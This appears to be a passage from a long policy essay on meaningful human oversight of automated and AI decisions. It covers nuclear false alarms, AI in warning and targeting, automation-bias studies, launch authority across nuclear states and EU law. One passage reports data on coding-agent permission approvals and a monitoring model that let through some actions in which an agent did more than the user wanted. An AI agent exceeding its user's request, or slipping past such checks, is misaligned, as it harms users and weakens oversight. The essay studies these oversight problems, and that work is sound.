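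Fear of impeachment might not stop the president either. Singh cites a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, in a hypothetical war where the alternative was heavy American losses. An emergency exception to a first-use rule would therefore have to be very narrow, and someone other than the president would have to confirm the emergency.

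Even honest officials tend to overuse an urgent approval route. Britain has a fast track for communications data requests, intended only for urgent operational needs. IPCO reports that public authorities graded so many requests as urgent that its staff came under pressure and had to work with the authorities to reduce the number.

Making ordinary approval faster removes much of the reason for exceptions. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to treat every drunk-driving case as an emergency that let police take blood without a warrant, even though alcohol steadily leaves the body. One of its reasons was that officers in many states could now reach a judge quickly by telephone or computer. Utah's electronic system gives its police the same quick access. But faster approval benefits the suspect only if the judge has time to read the affidavit.

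## What the person deciding can see, and in how much time

A judge who has three minutes and only the detective's affidavit still has the legal power to refuse a warrant. The finance manager can end up in much the same position. Suppose the accounting software starts using AI to prepare payments, and the manager has to clear 200 of them by five o'clock. For each payment, the software shows a one-line summary, a score such as "98% match", and two buttons, "approve" and "refuse". Approving takes one click. Refusing opens a form for written reasons and sends a copy to the head of purchasing.

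The manager still has to sign before any money moves. But whoever designed the screen chose which facts the manager sees, left out the option of calling the supplier, set the deadline and made agreeing easier than refusing. As a result, the manager may make hardly any of the judgments despite having full authority over the decision.

Nuclear warning is an extreme case. A president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide, and everything the president knows about the attack comes through sensors, computers and officers.

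### Two kinds of sensor

American warning satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning missile engine, while ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile. In their Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this combination "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a critical feature of the system.

The two methods rely on different physics, so they tend to produce different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile's flame to a satellite, but it gives no radar echo. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, but the moon doesn't look like a missile engine to an infrared sensor.

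Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. The satellites detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm one day in a thousand. When they raise an alarm, the chance it is real is only about one in a thousand, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks. If the radars are equally accurate and err independently, an alarm from both raises the chance to about one in two. If the radars detect nothing, the chance drops to about one in 100,000.

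Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand. A satellite alarm alone then raises the chance to about one in two. Officers could safely dismiss the same alarm on a quiet day, even though the satellites are equally reliable on both days.

Cross-checking two warning signals works only if they stay separate until somebody compares them. If both pass through the same computer first, a fault in it can make both appear to confirm an attack.

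### False alarms

In 1979 American officers held 1,544 conference calls about routine events and another 78 about possible threats to North America, more than four calls a day in total. These "missile display conferences" linked duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. If the danger looked more serious, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers. Hart and Goldwater counted four of those in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Officers had never held the final level of conference, which would have included the president.

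Officers therefore had a lot of practice dismissing false alarms. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

#### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into NORAD's live display. The simulation was designed to look convincing, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

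In a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while radars that were working normally detected none. The satellites detected no launches either. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the conflict within a minute, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. The conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off anyway, though the president was not on board.

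Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews went to their planes. He was reassured that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The officers could override the mistake only because they had a second source to compare with the display.

People higher up saw less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a military assistant, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski first heard a reason to doubt these numbers when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president. The Archive dates these calls to the November alarm, but Kimball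 (2019) dates them to June 1980.

#### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Some minutes later the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

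Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They told Senate investigators they had decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

A failed computer chip worth less than 50 cents had caused the alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see the error, because they had no display of what the computer was sending to the other posts.

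Ending the alert still took 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, finds no good explanation for the delay. NORAD reported all clear about three minutes after the first alarm. Eleven minutes later the Pentagon opened a conference, and ten minutes after that it moved to the more serious kind, which launched the Pacific Command's airborne command post. Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists that had no entry for a display they didn't trust.

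The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again. This time the Pentagon's conference lasted two minutes, but Strategic Air Command waited another 13 minutes to end its alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people had recognised the error and prevented anything irrevocable. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because operators gave so much weight to random numbers even though their own sensors contradicted them. Both are partly right. The officers judged correctly and quickly, but under their procedures the response to the alarm continued long after the officers had stopped believing it.

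The repairs were sensible. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing the lines with messages in the attack format. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

#### Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from new Soviet satellites. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that the computer rated the warning's reliability as high. The system then reported more launches, for a total of five.

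Petrov had no confirmation from radar or the telescope. He had also been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he doubted that anyone would start a war with five. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he wasn't certain. He was contradicting a machine whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause. The satellite viewed a missile base in Montana from a low angle, to keep sunlight out of its sensors. That night the sun, the base and the satellite lined up in a way that may have let high clouds reflect sunlight into the sensors. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could cause a false signal in only one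 of the two.

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. He could neither order nor block a launch, and several command centres above him would also have assessed the alarm. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a "preliminary command" to connect the system. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Petrov may have prevented a preliminary command, which would itself have been dangerous during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

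### Buying time

Unlike American presidents, Soviet leaders had a plan that didn't depend on deciding before the missiles landed. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based forces and still be able to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but those could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, although Podvig suspects the basic procedure hasn't changed.

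American presidents have kept the option of launching nuclear missiles promptly. According to the National Security Archive, one reason given in a directive that Ronald Reagan signed was to keep Moscow "uncertain". That uncertainty may discourage an attack, but keeping the option also leaves presidents with only ten minutes to decide whether to use it.

*De-alerting* means changing the missiles so nobody can launch them quickly. Technicians could remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, which would take days to reverse. Or they could lock open a switch inside each silo, so that someone would have to go there and close it before a launch. With either change, a 33-minute false alarm would be over before a missile was ready. The president would also have no reason to decide during the alarm, because an immediate order would achieve nothing.

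The main objection is that a crisis could set off a race to re-alert. Suppose the United States and Russia have both removed their warheads, and Russia starts putting some back as a precaution. American officers would see trucks arriving at Russian silos and hurry to do the same. Each side would fear that the other might finish first and strike. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review made this objection, warning that an adversary might have an incentive to attack before re-alerting was complete.

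Submarines weaken the objection, because a country that won the race would still face retaliation from missiles at sea. They don't eliminate it, because leaders in a crisis might still want to destroy as many of the other side's weapons as they could.

A president could avoid the race to return warheads to missiles by keeping the missiles ready but dropping the plans to launch them on warning. A later president could reverse that decision in minutes, and Russia would have no way to verify that the plans had been dropped. The change would still be worth making, because most of its benefit comes from giving the American president more time to decide, whether or not Russia believes the plans are gone.

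### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly addressed a different danger, that a machine might make the decision itself. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimball (2026) collects this and several similar promises in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, including Russia's declaration in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

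U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". The policy protects the human steps between the president's order and the launch. The same section presents AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. It sets no penalty and does not ban any particular system.

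The Senate's 2026 defence bill would go further by banning AI from deciding on nuclear use, but the ban becomes law only if the House accepts it and the president signs it.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that neither government had put this agreement in a written statement. According to China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", which doesn't specify what a person has to do.

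Critics argue that such pledges protect only the last step and leave everything before it unregulated. This is true of the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use the weapons, but less true of American policy as a whole. In its 2026 report to the conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and informing the president includes warning and planning. But the promise doesn't define what the human must do, so an officer who reads an AI's assessment aloud on a conference call could arguably satisfy it.

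In 2023, an American draft declaration on military AI included an international version of that wording. It asked governments to keep humans involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### AI in warning and planning

Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was more worried that AI could influence decisions indirectly. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on Russian troop movements, and the summary might feed into a briefing for the president without anyone mentioning the model. By March 2026, the head of Strategic Command was telling Congress that AI was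 "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast amounts of data.

There are good reasons to use AI in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, to reduce false tracks. AI could also recognise a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings. A program looking for such patterns might well have noticed the random twos of 1980. Austin Long, a former Pentagon strategist, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system.

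Long may be right about how often alarms would occur, but people also need to be able to recognise a false one. In June 1980, the officers had three clues: blank sensors, numbers that made no sense, and screens that didn't match. If an AI system had combined all the data into one assessment, "attack under way, 94% confidence", and sent it to every command post, the officers might not have seen the blank sensors, the assessment would have looked coherent, and all the screens would have matched. Calling NORAD would have helped only if someone there could explain the 94% figure.

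A warning system can preserve the evidence that would expose a mistake by showing the combined assessment beside the raw data from each sensor and requiring the officer to compare them, as Strategic Air Command did after 1980. The comparison takes some time, but a faster warning is of little use if it removes that evidence.

Training a system is also difficult because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang point out in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that developers would have to rely on simulations. A system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn signs that mean nothing in practice, or mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

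In planning, AI could influence which options reach the president. Long considers most planning uses fairly low-risk, such as routing bombers or sorting satellite photographs, which analysts already do with machine learning. He sees more danger in a system that recommends courses of action. Such a system might offer a president three strikes, ranked by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. The president would still make the final choice, as every pledge requires, but the list would omit waiting for confirmation because waiting destroys no missiles.

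### Proposals to close the gap

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants to ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets and to keep warning systems that use AI physically disconnected from launch systems. Klare and Liang had also proposed separating warning from launch, so that a person would have to carry the output of one system to the other.

Separation would stop a software error from travelling straight from a sensor to a missile. It wouldn't help much against a false warning that people believe, since an officer can copy "attack confirmed" from one screen to another without questioning it. The ban on target selection would need careful definition, because machine learning already helps process the images that planners use to find targets.

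The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), a Senate bill, would set conditions for deploying AI that selects nuclear targets or supports lethal targeting. Before the military could put such a system into operation, a very senior Pentagon official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, including the names of the people accountable for the system's use. The bill would allow, with approval, something that Kimball would prohibit.

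Gillibrand is also more direct than the pledges about what a person needs in order to judge. The accountable person would need training in how the system fails, the "practical ability" to stop it, and enough information to understand its important outputs. But the duty to provide that information applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which could excuse giving the person very little when nobody can explain the model's reasoning.

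The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for independent, periodic reviews in every nuclear-armed country to find out where AI is in use and how it could fail. Shanahan makes a simpler request, that people who prepare nuclear options be required to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind them. Disclosure would take little effort, and the president can't discount an AI's contribution without knowing about it.

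The Federation of American Scientists also recommends testing the person and the AI as a team in realistic conditions. This matters because a good system and a capable officer can perform badly together.

### How well people check machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

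People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make some officers worse at checking a machine if it taught them just enough to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is only a rough guide to how officers would behave.

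Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. That shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

How well people and AI did together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at judging when to overrule the AI.

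The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's. Better AI doesn't necessarily make people better at checking it, because when a system is right more often than its overseer, the overseer has less reason to object and is less able to tell when an objection is justified.

More recent experiments also show people following bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half the doctors got correct suggestions throughout, and half got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9%, against 73.3% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But it does show that trained doctors missed enough of the errors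 to lower their scores.

In another 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured certain races. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they chose its members up to 90% of the time, even though they had the final say.

### Approving what an agent asks

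Users of AI agents face less time pressure than a nuclear officer but make many more decisions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. The company saw this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Like a judge's 98% approval rate, the figure alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether the harmful requests are among the 7% that users refuse.

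Anthropic responded by letting a second model decide many of the requests. In its tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. Anthropic did not report how many of those 52 a person would have caught, so it is unclear whether the model checks actions better than a tired user does. It is clearly better than no check, which many users choose when the requests become annoying.

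Experienced users seem to supervise differently. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. In the pilots' terms, these users had moved from consent to exception. That may be a sensible use of attention for code they can restore from a backup, but an interruption comes too late once a payment has been made or a database deleted.

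Asking people fewer questions would probably help more than urging them to concentrate. If the agent can edit files freely inside a closed-off copy of the project, the software can ask only about actions that affect the outside world.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. Citing evidence on human checking, he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them and that the policies can make things worse.

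Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags claimants for fraud, and tests show that it often flags innocent people. Without a human reviewer, the office would probably have to abandon it. If a caseworker must approve every accusation, the office can present the software as safe and buy it. The caseworker has 80 files a day and no way to see why the software flagged someone, so most of the false accusations go through. When one of them causes a scandal, the office and the software company can blame the caseworker who approved it.

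Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, including slowing a process down, treating the people it affects with dignity, and giving someone responsibility for the result. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her case to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that putting a human into a badly designed system often fails, but they think lawmakers should specify what the human is for and provide what the job requires. The EU AI Act partly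 does this by requiring that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's limits and stay aware of automation bias.

These replies justify keeping a person involved, but they don't answer Green's objection to using the person as an excuse. Someone can be responsible for a decision without having had a real chance to make a different one. Green's proposal adds an earlier decision about whether to use the software at all, when people have months to decide and can test the whole arrangement. The caseworker can stay under this proposal. Gillibrand's bill would do something similar for military AI.

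### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Agahi reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military was using AI in the campaign to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

It is much less clear whether AI contributed to this strike. *Newsweek* reported in November that the military's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The magazine cited press accounts in which American officials attributed the attack on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

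Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Outdated intelligence can get people killed even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had identified the wrong building, and Long suggests that AI might reduce such mistakes. If the file on the Minab site was old, a careful officer who relied on the same file could also have approved the strike.

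Speed could have made such an error harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the work, and planners had probably prepared some targets long before, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. To establish whether a person really judged this strike, investigators would need to know who approved the target, how old the images were, whether the approver could see their date, and what happened to the reported warnings. They can't learn any of this from Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision.

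## Choosing who holds the judgment

When a rule requires a human to make the final decision, someone still has to choose that person. In May 2011, the Mississippi was close to flooding Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people, and the decision about how to respond fell to Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers. He ordered a levee on the Missouri side blown up to lower the river, although the water would cover 130,000 acres of farmland and around 100 homes.

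Whether Walsh was a good choice depends on at least six properties:

- *Competence* is the ability to tell a good proposal from a bad one in the time available. Walsh had the Corps's engineers and river forecasts to help him.
- *Power to refuse* means that a refusal holds and doesn't ruin the person who gives it. The levee's operating plan left the decision to Walsh.
- *Independence from the proposer* was his weakest point, because the Corps proposed the explosion, approved it and carried it out.
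- *Answerability* means that others can demand reasons and impose consequences. Missouri sued to stop Walsh and lost, and farmers sued the government for compensation.
- *Availability* means that people can reach the holder before it is too late. Walsh was on a boat on the river.
- *Legitimacy* is a claim to decide that the people affected have reason to accept. Nobody had elected Walsh, but he was acting under a 1928 law, and the government had paid for the right to flood the land.

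Other candidates would have met some of these criteria better and others worse. A university hydrologist would have been more independent, but the farmers had no reason to accept a professor's decision to flood their land. Missouri's governor had been elected, but only by voters on one side of the river, and would have had only a few days to learn about levees.

The flood plan dealt with this by splitting the decision. Congress chose the land decades before the flood. The operating plan set a river level of 61 feet at Cairo as the point for considering the explosion, and Walsh judged whether that night's flood justified it. The decision therefore had a mandate from elected politicians and drew on an engineer's knowledge. Splitting the decision works less well when legislators can't describe the dangerous cases in advance.

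### Leaders and councils in other nuclear states

The United States leaves the decision to launch nuclear weapons to one elected person, who has a strong mandate and is easy to reach but may know little about nuclear war. Lewis and Tertrais compared this with how the other eight nuclear-armed states make the decision. They relied on short official texts, retired officials and some unnamed sources, so their account is more reliable on who has legal authority than on what would happen in a crisis.

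| State | Who decides | Who else takes part | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | Two officials who authenticate the order | Whether the head of the armed forces must agree |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff | How authority passes on in an emergency |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Whether either of them can block an order |
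| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | A second council of military and technical chiefs | Whether the ministers have a vote or only a voice |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers | The military staff that manages the weapons | Whether civilians or officers would prevail |
| China | Central Military Commission | Perhaps the Communist Party's top committee | Whether anyone but Xi Jinping has a say |

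#### Britain and France

Britain and France leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to one leader. Lewis and Tertrais consider France, along with Russia, closest to the American model. They group Britain with India, Pakistan and Israel, where they expect a prime minister to share the decision with colleagues even if the law doesn't require it. In Britain, one civilian and one military official must authenticate the prime minister's order. The historian Peter Hennessy thought the chief of the defence staff also had to add his own codes, which would amount to a veto, but former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that Hennessy was wrong.

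A British prime minister can take office without winning a general election. Liz Truss did so in 2022 with 81,326 votes from members of her party, and she held the authority to launch nuclear weapons for seven weeks. Her fall also shows an advantage of the British system, because a prime minister who loses the support of colleagues can be gone within days, while removing an American president takes much longer.

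In 1962 France switched to electing its president by popular vote, partly to give legitimacy to an office that could order a nuclear strike. The president can order one without consulting anyone. A "security chain", usually made up of military police who report to the defence minister's office, checks that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. These police are independent of the commanders they watch, but they have no authority to judge whether the order is wise.

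#### Russia's briefcases

The Russian president and defence minister reportedly each have a briefcase called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has a third. The briefcases connect the leaders to one another and to the military. Lewis and Tertrais describe the Chegets as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch.

Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president. But Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, wrote in 2003 that the three men prepare the authorisation together. If all three must take part, Russia has a three-person rule at the top, where the United States has none. If the other two only confirm that the order is genuine, the president decides alone. Lewis and Tertrais leave open which is true. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have ordered a launch without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then his prime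 minister.

Even a real veto would give limited protection, because the president can dismiss both men. Another drawback of the arrangement is that the General Staff holds the launch codes, which gives the officers who are supposed to obey much of the physical ability to launch.

#### India and Pakistan

India appears to have tried to separate mandate from expertise. Only the Political Council, which reportedly consists of the prime minister, four senior ministers and the national security adviser, can authorise nuclear use. The military chiefs and the heads of the nuclear and missile programmes sit on an Executive Council, which carries out the Political Council's directives. Under India's official military doctrine of 2017, however, the final decision "rests solely with the prime minister". If so, the other ministers are advisers, and India's system is closer to Britain's than the two-council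 structure implies.

Pakistan formally has the most collective system. Its committee tries to reach consensus, and a retired general who ran the nuclear programme said in 2008 that a majority vote would be enough if it couldn't. The army's history of overthrowing governments is a better reason to expect it to prevail than the committee's membership. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that officers would in effect decide because they hold a majority, but they counted five civilians and five officers. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a commander of nuclear forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

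Including officers makes the group better informed, but it also gives unelected people a share in a decision that their own forces would carry out.

#### China and Israel

Chinese defence white papers put nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission. In 2019 its chairman, Xi, was the only civilian among its seven members, and Lewis and Tertrais thought the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be his alone. Between 2023 and January 2026, Xi's government removed or began investigating five of the other six members of the commission appointed in 2022. This supports their view, because members whom Xi can remove so easily are unlikely to outvote him.

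Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, appears to require the prime minister and at least one other authority, probably the defence minister, to approve their use. When Lewis and Tertrais were writing, Benjamin Netanyahu held both jobs. A rule that requires approval from two offices should therefore require that different people hold them.

#### What a group costs

A council takes longer to decide than a single leader, but a majority of its members can be easier to reach. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of reaching any one minister in time. They then have a 99.1% chance of reaching at least three members of a five-member council, though only a 59% chance of reaching all five. This assumes that the ministers are in different places. If they are all in the capital, one missile could kill them all, and the survivors of a smaller attack would still have to agree.

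The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the vast majority of scenarios leave time to involve several decision-makers in a launch decision. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that procedures need not be the same in every situation. They also found little evidence that enemies take a country's threats less seriously when its launch authority is more collective. That weakens a common argument for sole authority, though it is hard to know what an enemy's leaders privately believe. *NC3 Decision Making* notes that there have been serious proposals for changing who holds nuclear authority, but little systematic comparison of them.

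The case for a group is therefore strongest for first use, when there is time to talk. That case depends on members who can vote against the leader without losing their jobs, and few of these councils seem to have such members.

### Blame without control

Some people who hold the judgment are answerable for the outcome but have little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and the company behind it.

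In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

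Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She did neglect her job, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had designed a job in which a person alone in a car had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and research on automation had long shown that people do this badly.

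One way to find a crumple zone is to ask what the operator could have changed. The finance manager with 200 payments to clear by five o'clock can refuse any of them, but didn't choose the deadline, the one-line summaries or the number of payments. If a forged invoice gets through, whoever set those conditions should be held responsible too.

### When a score is the decision

Sometimes the official decision-maker merely passes on a decision made elsewhere. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision, because its customers decided whether to lend.

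European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a credit agency, argued that it only did the calculation and that the lender made the decision. This argument would have let both escape the restriction, since the lender couldn't explain the calculation.

The EU Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Such scoring is lawful only with the person's explicit consent, when a contract makes it necessary, or under a law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards generally include a right to have a human look at the case.

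The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court did not set a percentage. Like the Utah judges' approval rate, a percentage alone couldn't show whether the lender's staff check each file or just follow the score. It would help to know whether the staff had other information, and what happened to staff who lent to someone with a low score.

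### What EU law asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act addresses the same weakness by setting conditions for the person who oversees the machine. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring and many uses in hiring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

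- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

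These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

The Act is fairly good on the overseer's competence and power to refuse, but it does much less to protect the overseer's independence. A bank can appoint an employee whose manager bought the scoring system and treats each override as a delay. Article 14 also doesn't generally require human approval before a system acts, so the system can act by default while someone monitors it and can stop it. The rule that two people must confirm a face match is an exception.

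### Whoever configures the agent

Authority can also move to someone who never sees a case. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift leverage within organisations to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions, rather than removing power struggles.

Suppose a company requires a department head to approve payments above $500, and an AI agent makes the payments. An engineer changes the limit in the agent's settings to $50,000. The department head still has the formal right to approve payments, but hardly any now require approval, so the engineer has taken over most of the judgment without approving any payments.

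Shariff would treat the power to configure an agent as a form of authority and record it like any other. Each record would state who may do what, to which object, in what context and on what justification. It would also contain a score for how far actual practice departs from the official rules. Auditors would estimate the score by comparing decision logs with those rules, mapping who influences whom, and questioning staff systematically. A separate audit would cover the people who design the agents. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm a score independently before anyone could use it.

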